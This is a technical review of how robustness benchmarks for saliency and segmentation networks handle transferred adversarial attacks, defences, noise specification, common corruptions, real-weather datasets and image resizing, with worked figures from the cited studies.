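The most damaging transferred attack reduces DGRL's performance about as much as the weaker noise does. The noise changes pixel values far more than the attack, so the perturbations keep some of their adversarial effect on other networks, but very little. Wang and colleagues suggest that the gradients of different networks may be orthogonal. A small step that raises one network's loss would then leave the other's almost unchanged.

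The survey includes three older detectors that use hand-written rules about colour and contrast instead of a neural network. They lost an average of 0.104 under the stronger noise, compared with 0.282 for the networks. Wang and colleagues did not test them on adversarial images. A stored suite would have made this easy, but it would have tested only whether attacks computed for other models transfer to these detectors.

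### Transfer varies with the source and the training

Li, Li and Yu (2019), in *ROSA*, claim the first successful attacks on salient object detectors, although Wang and colleagues make a similar claim for their survey. Their attack resembles DAG. They computed it on a network called DSS, with an L-infinity budget of 20 grey levels, and ran eight detectors on the resulting images from the dataset HKU-IS. The scores are F-measures in percent:

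| Detector | Clean | DSS's perturbations | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DSS | 87.13 | 51.08 | 36.05 |
| DCL | 86.82 | 56.84 | 29.98 |
| RFCN | 87.68 | 75.39 | 12.29 |
| Amulet | 84.94 | 75.63 | 9.31 |
| UCF | 81.64 | 75.03 | 6.61 |
| MDF | 82.05 | 80.99 | 1.06 |
| LEGS | 76.39 | 75.43 | 0.96 |
| MC | 75.31 | 74.65 | 0.66 |

The last three methods divide the image into segments and score each one separately. Li and colleagues call such methods "quite robust" to gradient-based attacks, because the gradients from different segments probably conflict. That might be true, but they never computed a gradient on any of the three, so their results show only that DSS's perturbations don't transfer to these methods.

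DCL lost nearly as much as DSS, possibly because the two have similar structures. A second experiment used more training data and a budget of 25. On HKU-IS, DSS fell from 87.50 to 0.74, while DCL fell only from 85.22 to 77.84. The attack did far more damage to DSS, its source model, than in the first experiment, yet the loss on DCL shrank from 30 points to 7. RFCN, which had lost much less than DCL in the first experiment, now lost more. The rate of transfer between two architectures is therefore not fixed, so a benchmark can't measure it once and correct for it.

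Wang, Wan and Tang (*LeNo*, 2023) found much stronger transfer than the survey. They ran PGD on GateNet with a budget of 20, which lowered GateNet's F-measure on the ECSSD dataset from 0.9438 to 0.2741. On the same adversarial images, EDNet dropped from 0.9476 to 0.4351, PFSNet from 0.9461 to 0.5938 and PiCANet from 0.8770 to 0.6846. PiCANet's loss of 0.19 is over thirty times its largest transfer loss in the survey. Perturbation size surely explains part of the difference, since the survey's perturbations were typically only about half a grey level.

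They also attacked BBSNet, which takes a depth map as well as a colour image. On NJU2K, its score fell from 0.9074 to 0.3397, even though they left the depth maps unchanged. Two other depth-based models, CoNet and MobileSal, scored 0.7952 and 0.7711 on the images made to attack BBSNet.

Attacks seem to transfer better between models that share an encoder, the part of a network that extracts features. *Semantic change detection* models compare two satellite images of a place and label what has changed. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026), PGD had a mean success rate of 88.11% on the source model and 4.43% on the others. The highest transfer rate, 26.59%, was from CPGNet to BGSNet, which use the same encoder. The rate from BGSNet to CPGNet was 12.76%, so the similarity of two models doesn't by itself determine the transfer rate.

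*SwitchPatch* (2025) reports an average success rate of 54% for patches transferred between SegFormer and SETR, two transformer segmentation models, and 31% for patches transferred between either of them and the convolutional DeepLabV3. A suite made on SegFormer would therefore probably put other transformers at a disadvantage.

### Fixation models and attacks on hidden layers

In *Adversarial Attacks against Deep Saliency Models*, Borji, Che and colleagues (2019) attacked twelve versions of five fixation predictors, using each version's own layers to compute the attack. The attack needs only the first part of a network. On SalGAN, for example, it runs the image up to a middle layer with 1,024 feature maps of 6 × 8 values, selects 32 of the maps, and changes the image until those maps differ strongly from the original image's. A targeted version instead makes them match the maps of a second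 "guide" image, so that the model predicts fixations where the guide's salient regions are.

The untargeted attack lowered the correlation between predicted and human fixation maps for every version, from 0.70–0.81 before the attack to between −0.16 and −0.47 after it. The negative values mean that the models tended to predict fixations where people did not look. After the targeted attack, the correlations were between 0.27 and 0.42.

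Borji and colleagues class this as a black-box attack with partial access, but it uses the target's gradients, so by the usual definition it is a white-box attack that doesn't need the whole network. The attack transferred weakly, even between two versions of the same predictor with the same base network, one using a single image scale and the other using two. A stored set of adversarial images for fixation models would therefore reveal little about any model except the one used to generate it.

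### Adversarial clouds

The first benchmark of this kind for satellite images hides the perturbation in weather. Sun, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Defense against Adversarial Cloud Attack on Remote Sensing Salient Object Detection*, started from EORSSD, a dataset of 2,000 satellite images with 600 for testing. They made one copy with ordinary synthetic clouds and another with adversarial ones. The formula for a cloudy image is

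$$\hat{I} = I \odot E \odot (1-M) + M$$

where I is the clean image, E the exposure, M the cloud mask and ⊙ multiplication pixel by pixel. The attack adjusts E by up to 0.06 and M by up to 0.03, while a second network pushes it towards clouds that look ordinary. At a pixel of brightness 0.5 under a cloud of 0.2, raising both by the full amount changes the result from 0.60 to 0.638, or nearly 10 grey levels. The authors compare their attack with others limited to 8, so the budgets aren't quite equal.

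They computed the perturbations on a detector named DAFNet. The F-measures for it and three other detectors are:

| Detector | Clean | Ordinary cloud | Adversarial cloud | Loss from ordinary cloud | Further loss from the attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DAFNet | 0.905 | 0.825 | 0.257 | 0.080 | 0.568 |
| BASNet | 0.807 | 0.727 | 0.640 | 0.080 | 0.087 |
| U²-Net | 0.789 | 0.617 | 0.550 | 0.172 | 0.067 |
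| RRNet | 0.909 | 0.835 | 0.748 | 0.074 | 0.086 |

For U²-Net, the cloud itself causes most of the 0.239 loss, and the attack adds only 0.067. Without ordinary clouds as a baseline, a user would attribute the whole loss to the attack.

The same experiments show that the attack that does the most damage to the source model isn't always the best one to store. DAFNet, the source, scored 0.138 under PGD and 0.288 under FGSM, but RRNet scored slightly lower on FGSM's images (0.682) than on PGD's (0.703). VMIFGSM, an iterated FGSM that smooths the gradient between steps, was about as strong as PGD on DAFNet and reduced RRNet's score to 0.581.

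### Defences tested on images made for the undefended model

Three of these papers also propose a defence. Li and colleagues' defence, ROSA, divides the image into *superpixels*, small regions of similar colour, and randomly shuffles the pixels within each one to break up the perturbation. After the detector runs, a restoration step adjusts the saliency map so that nearby pixels of similar colour get similar values. LeNo adds noise with learned strengths to the network's early features and uses one channel of the output stage to estimate it. Sun and colleagues put a separate network, DefenseNet, in front of the detector to remove the cloud.

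| Study | Model attacked | Defence | Attack computed through the whole defence? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wang and colleagues | SRM, DGRL and PiCANet, each in turn | None | Not applicable |
| Borji and colleagues | Each of the twelve versions | None | Not applicable |
| Li and colleagues | DSS, and the retrained DSS inside ROSA | ROSA | No, only through the detector |
| Wang, Wan and Tang | GateNet and BBSNet without the defence | LeNo | No |
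| Sun and colleagues | DAFNet without the defence | DefenseNet | No |

Li and colleagues came closest to computing an attack against the full defense. On HKU-IS, their defense, ROSA, raised DSS's score under attack from 0.74% to 83.52%. When they recomputed the perturbations on the retrained DSS inside ROSA, the defended model still scored 83.18%. Retraining therefore explains little of the gain, but they computed the new perturbations without accounting for ROSA's shuffling or restoration steps.

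The evidence for LeNo is weaker. On the NLPR dataset, BBSNet scored 0.1976 on adversarial images computed for it, and 0.7574 with LeNo. CoNet scored 0.7736 on the same images without any defence, because they were computed for a different network. LeNo changes BBSNet's weights as well as adding noise, so the images may have become less effective only because they were computed for the old weights. A useful control would be to retrain BBSNet for as long without the noise and test it on the same images.

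Weak attacks make such comparisons even less informative. Wang, Wan and Tang also used the attack of Li and colleagues, which lowered the undefended PFSNet's score on HKU-IS only from 0.9434 to 0.9363. PFSNet scored lower with the defences, at 0.9230 with LeNo and 0.8826 with ROSA. Because the attack barely affected PFSNet, the test mostly measured how much the defences reduce its accuracy on ordinary photographs.

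Sun and colleagues report a "white-box" defence, meaning that DefenseNet was trained on the type of attack it faced, not that the attacker knew about DefenseNet. DefenseNet raised DAFNet's score from 0.257 to 0.823 on adversarial clouds, but only from 0.133 to 0.327 on VMIFGSM's images, which it had not trained on.

### Attacking through the defence

An adaptive evaluation gives the attacker full knowledge of the defence. If d is the defence and f the detector, the attack has to maximise

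$$L\big(f(d(x+\delta)),\, y\big) \quad \text{instead of} \quad L\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

DefenseNet is an ordinary convolutional network, so an attacker can compute the gradient through DefenseNet and DAFNet together and run PGD as usual.

Attacking a defence that adds noise takes more computation if the noise changes on every run. Suppose the average gradient at one input value is +0.02, but the noise makes it vary with a standard deviation of 0.1. A single run gives the right sign only 58% of the time. Averaging 100 runs reduces the standard deviation to 0.01 and gives the right sign 98% of the time, but takes 100 times as much computation. If LeNo's noise stays fixed after training, averaging is unnecessary because adding a constant to a feature doesn't change its gradient. Ordinary PGD on the defended network is then already an adaptive attack.

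Gradients can be passed through ROSA's shuffling, although Li and colleagues argue that they can't because it has no learnable parameters. Shuffling only moves pixel values to new positions, so an attacker who knows the order can move each gradient back to the pixel it belongs to. If the order is random, the attacker can again average the gradients over many shuffles. For example, suppose the gradients at the four positions of a small superpixel are 0.4, −0.1, 0.2 and −0.3. Each pixel is equally likely to land in any position, so if the gradients stay about the same from one shuffle to the next, the average for every pixel is 0.05. The attack should therefore raise all four pixel values. Shuffling leaves the perturbation (8, 8, 8, 8) unchanged, but may put (8, −8, 8, −8) in an order that does no harm.

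An adaptive attack on ROSA would recolour whole superpixels. It could hold their boundaries fixed during each step and recompute them afterwards. The restoration step wouldn't block the gradients the attack needs, since Li and colleagues train through it. ROSA might still keep some robustness because the attacker can no longer choose each pixel's change separately, but the published scores don't show how much.

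Some defences do block gradients. One of ROSA's competitors reduces colours to 3 bits per channel, and this rounding stops gradients just as it does in brain programming. Attackers usually get around this by rounding the image when computing the prediction, but treating the rounding as if it did nothing when computing the gradient. The resulting direction is only approximate but often good enough to guide an attack.

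Some defences fail even against non-adaptive attacks, which don't take the defence into account. Under such an attack, DSS with JPEG compression scored only 12.61% on the HKU-IS images.

### An attacker without access

The best argument for stored images is that many real attackers can't see the model either, since a company may keep its detector's weights secret, for example. A white-box attack is too pessimistic for this threat, so transfer is the right thing to measure.

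A real attacker, however, can choose a source model that resembles the target, combine several sources, or query the target and keep the perturbations that work. A single stored set fixes all these choices in advance. Using several sources helps, provided the benchmark leaves out each model's own perturbations. In the survey's results, the worst score on perturbations computed for another network is then 0.772 for SRM, 0.780 for DGRL and 0.842 for PiCANet. PiCANet's lead is then evidence about robustness to attackers without access to the model, at least those who use these two sources and this attack.

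### How far better attacks can raise transfer

The strength of a transfer attack also depends on when it was made. *SegTrans* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) increased transfer between segmentation models by showing the source network only random parts of the image while computing the perturbation. At a budget of 8/255 on Pascal VOC, two target models kept the mIoU shown below, calculated by subtracting the published losses from the clean scores.

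| Attack | DeepLabV3+ with ResNet-101, attacked from FCN with ResNet-50 | PSPNet with ResNet-50, attacked from FCN with MobileNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 75.62 | 71.54 |
| PGD | 37.69 | 47.82 |
| SegPGD | 34.28 | 48.86 |
| CosPGD | 36.47 | 42.72 |
| MI-FGSM (FGSM repeated with momentum) | 24.52 | 34.48 |
| EBAD (several source models) | 25.71 | 32.81 |
| SegTrans | 13.02 | 28.40 |

SegPGD and CosPGD are much stronger than PGD on the source model but have little or no advantage over it when transferred to other models. Across all twelve comparisons on Pascal VOC and Cityscapes, SegTrans lowered mIoU by an average of 8.5 points more than EBAD and 21.7 points more than PGD.

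Part of SegTrans's gain over PGD probably comes from using more of the allowed perturbation. Both attacks can change each value by up to 8 grey levels, but the signal-to-noise ratios Song and colleagues report imply a typical change of 7.6 for SegTrans and 3.3 for PGD. MI-FGSM, at about 6.3, is a fairer comparison, and SegTrans beats it by an average of 9.8 points.

The SegTrans paper also says that the choice of source model has little effect, but its results contradict this. Perturbations computed on an FCN reduced the PSPNet's mIoU to 1.68 when the FCN had the same ResNet-50 backbone, to 8.99 when it had ResNet-101 and to 28.40 when it had MobileNet. SegTrans perturbations computed on the PSPNet itself reduced it to 5.18, so those from the FCN with the shared backbone did more damage. Stored images are therefore worth keeping as extra candidates in a per-model attack set, where they can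 expose a weak white-box attack.

Suites built from older transfer attacks can overstate a model's robustness, even against attackers who have no access to it. DeepLabV3+ would have scored 37.69 mIoU on a suite made with PGD on FCN, almost three times its score under SegTrans with the same source model and budget. The size of the error for saliency suites is unknown, because Song and colleagues tested only segmentation models, all of them convolutional. Makers of a stored suite can keep the old images for comparison, add a new set when a better transfer attack appears, and label each set with its source model, attack and date.

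## Noise and common corruptions

Random noise doesn't depend on any model, so a stored set of noisy images, unlike a stored set of adversarial images, tests every network on equal terms. Other researchers can also add the same noise to new photographs if the benchmark's makers have described it completely. The description of the Olague suite, however, leaves the strength of the speckle noise uncertain by a factor of eleven.

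### What a description of noise has to contain

For Gaussian noise, a program draws a number z from the standard normal distribution for each pixel value x and computes

$$x' = \text{clip}(x + \sigma z,\; 0,\; 255)$$

The standard deviation σ sets the typical size of the change, but only together with the pixel scale. "Gaussian noise of 30" could mean any of these:

| Noise in the code | Pixel scale of the image | Typical change in grey levels, before clipping |
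| --- | --- | --- |
| σ = 30 | 0–255 | 30 |
| Variance 30 | 0–255 | 5.5 |
| σ = 30/255, or 0.118 | 0–1 | 30 |
| σ = 30 | 0–1 | 7,650 |
| σ = 0.118 | 0–255 | 0.118 |

If noise with σ = 30, meant for a 0–255 image, is added to a 0–1 image, clipping sends nearly every value to 0 or 1. A mid-grey value has only a 1.3% chance of landing in between, so the photograph turns into random dots in eight pure colours. In the opposite mistake, noise with σ = 0.118 is added to a 0–255 image and disappears when the values are rounded to whole numbers. Variances are harder to compare because the conversion factor is 255². A σ of 30 grey levels is a variance of 0.0138 on the 0–1 scale, which is more than the variance of the weaker noise in the saliency survey by Wang and colleagues (0.01, or a σ of 25.5 grey levels).

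Clipping also changes the noise. With σ = 30, noise would push a pixel value of 20 below 0 a quarter of the time. Setting those results to 0 raises the average from 20 to 24.5 and reduces the standard deviation to about 24, so dark areas become brighter and their noise is weaker than the stated σ. Code that converts to 8-bit integers without clipping can cause larger errors, because −10 wraps around to 246.

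A program can add noise to an image by drawing one value per pixel and applying it to all three colour channels, or by drawing a separate value for each channel. Kamann and Rother (2019), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, call the first luminance noise, which looks grey, and the second chrominance noise, which looks coloured. At σ = 30, luminance noise changes a pixel's average brightness by about 30 grey levels, while chrominance noise changes it by only about 17 (30/√3) because the independent draws partly cancel.

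The distribution matters too. Kamann and Rother wanted noise like that of real cameras, which they describe as stronger in dark areas, and used

$$I'_c = \log_2\big(2^{I_c} + w\,(L + C_c)\big)$$

where I_c is the intensity of channel c between 0 and 1, L the shared noise, C_c the separate noise and w a weight for the severity. With w = 0.1 and a noise sum of 1, a black value rises by 0.14 and a white one by 0.07. Speckle noise does the reverse.

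The random seed matters least for a dataset average. In Kamann and Rother's Cityscapes results, the standard deviation of the mIoU under noise is at most 0.2 points, presumably over repeated draws. But nobody can reproduce an individual noisy image without the seed. The description should also give the order of steps, because downscaling an image after adding noise weakens the noise.

### Fifteen corruptions at five severities

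Most groups avoid choosing all this themselves by using the common corruptions of Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied fifteen algorithms to the validation images of ImageNet, a large classification dataset:

| Group | Corruptions |
| --- | --- |
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
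| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic, pixelation, JPEG |

Shot noise simulates the random arrival of photons, and impulse noise is a colour version of salt-and-pepper noise. Each of the 15 corruptions has five severities, which makes 75 versions of every image. Some corruptions also vary between images at the same severity, so the fog pattern, for example, differs from image to image. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the corruptions and ask anyone who does to disclose it, because the benchmark is meant to measure how models perform under conditions not seen in training.

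The corruptions aren't equally hard, so the benchmark divides a model's error on each corruption by that of AlexNet, an early network. The average of the fifteen ratios, in percent, is the mean corruption error (mCE). ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7. On clean images it makes 55% as many errors as AlexNet (23.9% against 43.5%), so its advantage over AlexNet is smaller on corrupted images. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) still uses AlexNet as the baseline when it reports mCE for four corrupted versions of ImageNet.

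### The same corruptions on segmentation

Kamann and Rother took most of these algorithms to segmentation and added their camera noise, a realistic lens blur and geometric distortion, for 19 corruptions in all. With three datasets (Cityscapes, Pascal VOC and ADE20K, which has 150 classes of everyday scenes), each model had to process almost 400,000 images. In place of the classification error they used the degradation D = 1 − mIoU. For a corruption c at severity s, their two measures are

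$$CD_c = \frac{\sum_s D_{s,c}}{\sum_s D^{ref}_{s,c}}, \qquad rCD_c = \frac{\sum_s (D_{s,c} - D_{clean})}{\sum_s (D^{ref}_{s,c} - D^{ref}_{clean})}$$

Corruption degradation (CD) compares how badly two models perform on corrupted images, while relative corruption degradation (rCD) compares how much performance they lose relative to clean images. Kamann and Rother print the rCD formula without the inner brackets, but the brackets are needed to match their explanation of it as a ratio of absolute losses.

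The reference is DeepLabV3+ with MobileNet-V2, a small backbone. Applying the formulas to the published Cityscapes mIoU scores for their largest backbone, Xception-71, gives:

| Corruption | MobileNet-V2 | Xception-71 | CD | rCD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 72.0 | 78.6 | | |
| Fog | 47.4 | 64.1 | 68% | 59% |
| Frost | 17.3 | 20.2 | 96% | 107% |
| Gaussian noise | 6.4 | 14.9 | 91% | 97% |
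| Lens blur | 70.5 | 76.4 | 80% | 147% |

A value below 100% means the model is more robust than the reference. Under frost, Xception-71 is therefore more robust by CD but less robust by rCD. It scores higher than the reference on frosted images, but it also drops further from its higher clean score. The 147% for lens blur comes from small losses, 2.2 points against the reference's 1.5, so Kamann and Rother left lens blur out of their averages. For noise, they averaged only the first three severities because the scores fell so much, which means the noise results aren't directly comparable with the rest.

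Within DeepLabV3+, backbones with better clean scores were usually more robust. However, replacing the network's multi-scale module with one found by an automated search that maximised clean performance raised Xception-71's clean mIoU from 78.6 to 78.8 but halved its score under Gaussian noise, from 14.9 to 7.3.

The same severity level can degrade images more on one dataset than on another. With Gaussian noise, Cityscapes images at severity 3 have a signal-to-noise ratio of 6.8, lower than the 7.3 for Pascal VOC images at severity 5. Some groups also define their own levels. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) uses "mild" and "strong" versions of Cityscapes, and a score at "strong" can't be compared with one at severity 3 or 5 without the underlying parameters.

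Corruptions that move pixels can also make the reference masks wrong for segmentation. An elastic distortion leaves the label of a classified image valid but shifts the outlines of its objects, so a correct prediction no longer matches the original mask. Kamann and Rother warped the masks along with the images for geometric distortion, while the calibration study used no geometric transformations. *ROSE-SAM3* (2026) argues for satellite images that changes in score are directly comparable only if the classes and reference labels stay the same.

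### The worst of fifteen corruptions

SemSegBench reports a model's lowest mIoU over the fifteen original corruptions and calls it the Generalization Ability Measure, or GAM. GAM₃ is the value at severity 3. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) use the same measure. They justify using severity 3 by citing earlier work by Michaelis and colleagues, who found severity 1 too weak and severity 5 too strong.

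They found that GAM₃ and the mean over corruptions correlate so highly that the two are interchangeable. That held for their models. Kamann and Rother's older ones give a different picture if their Cityscapes scores, averaged over severities, are combined both ways:

| Model | Clean | Mean over 19 corruptions | Lowest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepLabV3+, Xception-71 | 78.6 | 46.8 | 10.8 (impulse noise) |
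| GSCNN | 80.9 | 41.7 | 2.6 (impulse noise) |
| DeepLabV3+, MobileNet-V2 | 72.0 | 35.4 | 6.4 (Gaussian noise) |
| DilatedNet | 68.6 | 32.6 | 12.5 (snow) |

DilatedNet ranks last by mean score but first by minimum score. GSCNN scores best of the twelve models in that study under fog, frost and brightness changes, yet a worst-case measure would reflect only its failure on impulse noise. A minimum over corruptions measures how a model performs on the corruption it handles worst, and a benchmark that uses it should name that corruption.

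On ADE20K, SemSegBench found that models with transformer backbones had significantly better GAM₃ scores than those with convolutional ones. InternImage combined decent clean performance with good generalisation, although its performance still dropped a lot under corruption. DeepLabV3 generalised poorly. However, SemSegBench lists InternImage among the transformers even though its central operation is a deformable convolution, so some of the advantage credited to transformers may come from a convolutional network. Mask2Former allows a fairer comparison because SemSegBench ran it with both ResNet and transformer backbones while the rest of the architecture stayed the same.

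### Real fog, snow and night

The case for synthetic weather depends on whether it predicts performance in real weather. *ACDC* (2021) introduced a dataset of real weather, recorded over several days of driving in Switzerland. Each recording has only one condition (fog, night, rain or snow), and the dataset includes only the stretches where that condition was intense. It also includes recordings of the same scenes in normal conditions.

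Agnihotri and colleagues took models trained on Cityscapes and compared their mIoU on ACDC with their mIoU on corrupted Cityscapes validation images at severity 3. They report Pearson correlations, which are 1 for a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 for none. Their list of models has 26 combinations of architecture and backbone for Cityscapes, which is enough to estimate the uncertainty:

| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation | Approximate 95% interval for 26 models |
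| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean over all fifteen | All of ACDC | 0.759 | 0.53 to 0.89 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 0.72 to 0.94 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 0.40 to 0.84 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | −0.04 to 0.65 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | −0.13 to 0.60 |

The intervals treat the 26 models as independent, but six are different sizes of SegFormer, so the real uncertainty is larger. GAM₃ correlated slightly better with ACDC than the mean did.

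Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable enough proxy that researchers don't need to photograph real bad weather, though they say this doesn't hold for every type of corruption. The data don't fully support the general conclusion, mainly because the correlations use scores rather than drops from clean performance. Suppose one model scores 80 on clean images and another 60, and every kind of bad weather, real or synthetic, halves both scores. The real and synthetic scores would correlate perfectly even though the models are equally robust in relative terms. Clean performance alone might therefore produce much of the 0.759 correlation. Checking whether synthetic scores still predict ACDC scores among models with similar clean scores would test this.

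Synthetic frost, which is a photograph of ice crystals laid over the image, predicted performance in real fog about twice as well as synthetic fog did. This result also shows that resemblance to the real condition can't be what makes a corruption predictive here.

Training every model on Cityscapes makes the comparison fair but limits the conclusions it supports. ACDC differs from Cityscapes in location as well as weather, so part of each model's loss may come from the move to Switzerland. ACDC's normal-condition images could separate the two effects if masks were available for them. The results also don't cover models trained on several datasets or on the corruptions. Training on synthetic snow would probably raise a model's score on synthetic snow more than its score on real snow, and the correlation would then no longer hold. For Cityscapes models not trained on the corruptions, the evidence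 supports using the mean as a quick first ranking, but not as a replacement for tests in fog or at night.

### Corrupting part of the image

Whole-image noise can't show whether damage spreads, because there is no clean region left to look at. Marchiori Pietrosanti, Rossolini and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Spatial Robustness of DNNs via Natural and Adversarial Localized Corruptions*, restrict the corruption c to a mask M:

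$$x_M^c = c(x)\cdot M + x\cdot(1-M)$$

The mask M is 1 where the corruption applies and 0 elsewhere. Pixel accuracy is then computed separately inside and outside the mask. If half of an image is noisy and overall accuracy falls from 95% to 80%, accuracy might be 65% inside the mask and 95% outside, which means the damage stayed local. Or it might be 80% in both regions, which means the noise also degraded the model's predictions in the clean half.

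For natural corruptions, the program divides the image into patches and corrupts a random selection. A 2048 × 1024 image contains 32 patches of 256 × 256 pixels, so the program would corrupt 16 of them at a ratio of one half. For attacks, the region stays fixed, for instance at the centre or in a corner, and the relevant score is the accuracy outside it.

A single attack rarely flips every vulnerable pixel. Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues therefore attack the same region up to five times, each time targeting only the pixels not yet flipped, with L-infinity budgets of 16/255 and 32/255. A pixel counts as wrong if any of the attacks flipped it. This is stricter than the attack sets discussed earlier, which keep the worst single perturbation for each image. If one attack flips the left half of a scene and another flips the right half, the combined accuracy is 0%, although neither attack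 alone lowers it below 50%. The combined result shows which pixels an attacker could flip, but its accuracy may be lower than any single perturbation can produce.

Among the paper's 14 Cityscapes models, transformers were notably robust to localised natural corruptions but highly vulnerable to localised attacks. Convolutional models showed the opposite pattern. The paper attributes the transformers' vulnerability to global attention, which lets every part of an image influence every other. This is plausible because attention can fill in a noisy patch from its clean surroundings, but can also spread an adversarial signal from a small patch across the scene. The paper also averages the outputs of two models to get a better compromise between the two kinds of robustness.

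### The BRAVO challenge

BRAVO, a 2024 competition, went beyond weather and noise to objects the models had never seen. Vu, Valle and colleagues (2024), in *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024*, describe six sets of street scenes:

| Set | Contents | Images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ACDC | Real fog, night, rain and snow | not stated |
| SMIYC | Real scenes with unusual objects on the road | not stated |
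| Synrain | Synthetic raindrops on the lens | 500 |
| Synobjs | Synthetic objects from 26 unfamiliar classes | 656 |
| Synflare | Synthetic light flares | 308 |
| Out-of-context | Random backgrounds for road and sidewalk | 329 |

Entrants to the BRAVO Challenge could train on Cityscapes alone or on a mix of up to seven approved datasets. The semantic score combines mIoU with five measures of whether the model's confidence matches its correctness. *First Place Solution to the ECCV 2024 BRAVO Challenge* (2024) explains that these measures leave out pixels hidden by a flare or an unfamiliar object, so a model doesn't lose points for failing to identify what is behind them. A separate score measures whether low confidence reveals the unfamiliar objects, and the final index is the harmonic mean of the two scores.

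The winning entry fine-tuned DINOv2, a transformer pre-trained on a large set of unlabeled images. It reached an index of 77.9, compared with 47.1 for a SegFormer baseline. The best entry that used extra training datasets scored 62.6, but a different team built it, so the comparison with the winner doesn't isolate the effect of the extra data. Across all submissions, the semantic and unfamiliar-object scores were uncorrelated (R = −0.05).

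The winning team's own variations are more informative about robustness. A small transformer with a simple decoder reached an mIoU of 66.5 with DINOv2 pre-training and 44.9 with ordinary ImageNet pre-training. A convolutional baseline, DeepLabV3+ with ResNet-101, reached 65.3. A transformer backbone evidently does not guarantee robustness to corruptions, and studies that compare backbones should also report the pre-training.

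BRAVO's combined scores can hide such differences. The transformer with ImageNet pre-training had a semantic score of 62.8, compared with 45.3 for the SegFormer baseline, although its mIoU was 22.5 points lower. It scored higher because its confidence was much better calibrated. The mIoU is therefore a better measure than the combined score of how well a model labels pixels in the rain.

### Noise and attacks in one suite

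Ford and colleagues, cited by Kamann and Rother, found that training methods which improve adversarial robustness also help against many corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that Adversarial Logit Pairing, a defence that attackers had already bypassed, still made a classifier substantially more stable under common perturbations.

The scores nevertheless don't predict each other well. Across its segmentation models, SemSegBench found a positive but not strong correlation between GAM₃ and robustness to L2 attacks, the only attacks that left enough difference between models to compare them. In the study of localised corruptions, the type of model that did better under noise did worse under attack, so testing only one of the two would have led to choosing the wrong backbone for the other.

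Hendrycks and Dietterich's definitions explain why a suite shouldn't average the two. Corruption robustness is an expected value,

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\big[P(f(c(x)) = y)\big]$$

where the set of corruptions C is meant to approximate how often each one occurs in the world. Weather has a frequency, at least in principle, but an attacker chooses the perturbation, so adversarial robustness is a worst case.

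A single average over corruption and attack scores mostly reflects how many tests of each kind the benchmark includes. In a suite with fifteen corruptions and three attacks, a model that scores 60 under every corruption and 0 under every attack averages 50. A second model that scores 50 under every corruption and 30 under every attack averages 46.7 and ranks lower, although only the second has any resistance to attack. Giving the two groups equal weight reverses the order, with 30 for the first model and 40 for the second, but there is no principled reason to weight them equally. Reporting the mean over corruptions and the lowest score under attack in separate columns avoids having to choose a weight.

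## Resizing, cropping and saving the images

Most networks need images of a fixed or limited size, so a benchmark usually resizes its photographs at some point. Resizing an image after adding noise with a standard deviation of 30 changes the strength of that noise, so the test depends on which step comes first.

### Noise before or after resizing

Take a 480 × 640 photograph from ImgSal and a network that needs 224 × 224 pixels. The photograph has 307,200 pixels and the small copy 50,176, so each pixel of the copy stands for 6.1 pixels of the original. Noise added to the copy keeps its σ of 30. If the program adds the noise to the original and then averages the pixels down, the independent errors partly cancel. Averaging n of them divides the standard deviation by √n:

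$$\frac{30}{\sqrt{6.1}} \approx 12$$

The description "Gaussian noise, σ = 30, images of 224 × 224 pixels" fits both tests, although one has two and a half times as much noise as the other.

The resizing method matters as much as the order. These are approximate values for noise added to the 480 × 640 original:

| Resizing method | Source pixels behind each new pixel | Noise left from σ = 30 |
| --- | --- | --- |
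| Nearest neighbour | 1 | 30 |
| Bilinear without antialiasing | the 4 nearest, weighted | 20 |
| Area averaging | about 6 | 12 |
| Bilinear with antialiasing | about 24, weighted | 8 |

Antialiasing widens the resizing filter when an image shrinks, so that no source pixels are skipped. Pillow, a common Python image library, does this by default, while PyTorch's interpolation function does it only if the user turns it on. Two groups that both report using "bilinear" resizing can therefore end up with noise levels of 8 and 20.

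Resizing also changes patches and altered pixels. A 70 × 70 patch on the ImgSal original shrinks to about 25 pixels wide and 33 high, whereas a patch added after resizing stays at 70 × 70. If an attack alters 10,000 pixels of the original and the program then averages pixels in groups of six, about 18% of the resized pixels include an altered one, at roughly a sixth of its strength. Altering 10,000 pixels after resizing changes 20% of the image's pixels at full strength.

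Olague and colleagues don't specify whether they added noise before or after resizing the images to 224 × 224, but their files could show which. The difference between a clean copy and its noisy version should have a standard deviation near 30 if they added the noise last (slightly less, because of clipping) and a much lower one if they resized last. If they resized last, the noise would also differ between databases. Resizing a 400 × 300 photograph from FT merges only 2.4 pixels into one, which leaves a σ of about 19 by the same rule. Models would then look more robust on ImgSal than on FT because ImgSal's photographs are larger.

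### What resizing does to an attack

An attack arranges its changes, so the arrangement determines how much of it survives averaging. Suppose the budget is 8 grey levels and the program averages each 2 × 2 block into one pixel:

| Changes to the four source pixels | Change after averaging |
| --- | --- |
| +8, +8, +8, +8 | +8 |
| +8, +8, +8, −8 | +4 |
| +8, −8, +8, −8 | 0 |

If the signs of an FGSM perturbation were unrelated from pixel to pixel, shrinking the ImgSal photograph would typically reduce a change of 8 to 3.2. Smooth parts of the perturbation are reduced less, but even they may do less damage than before, because the attack fitted them to the network's response at a different scale.

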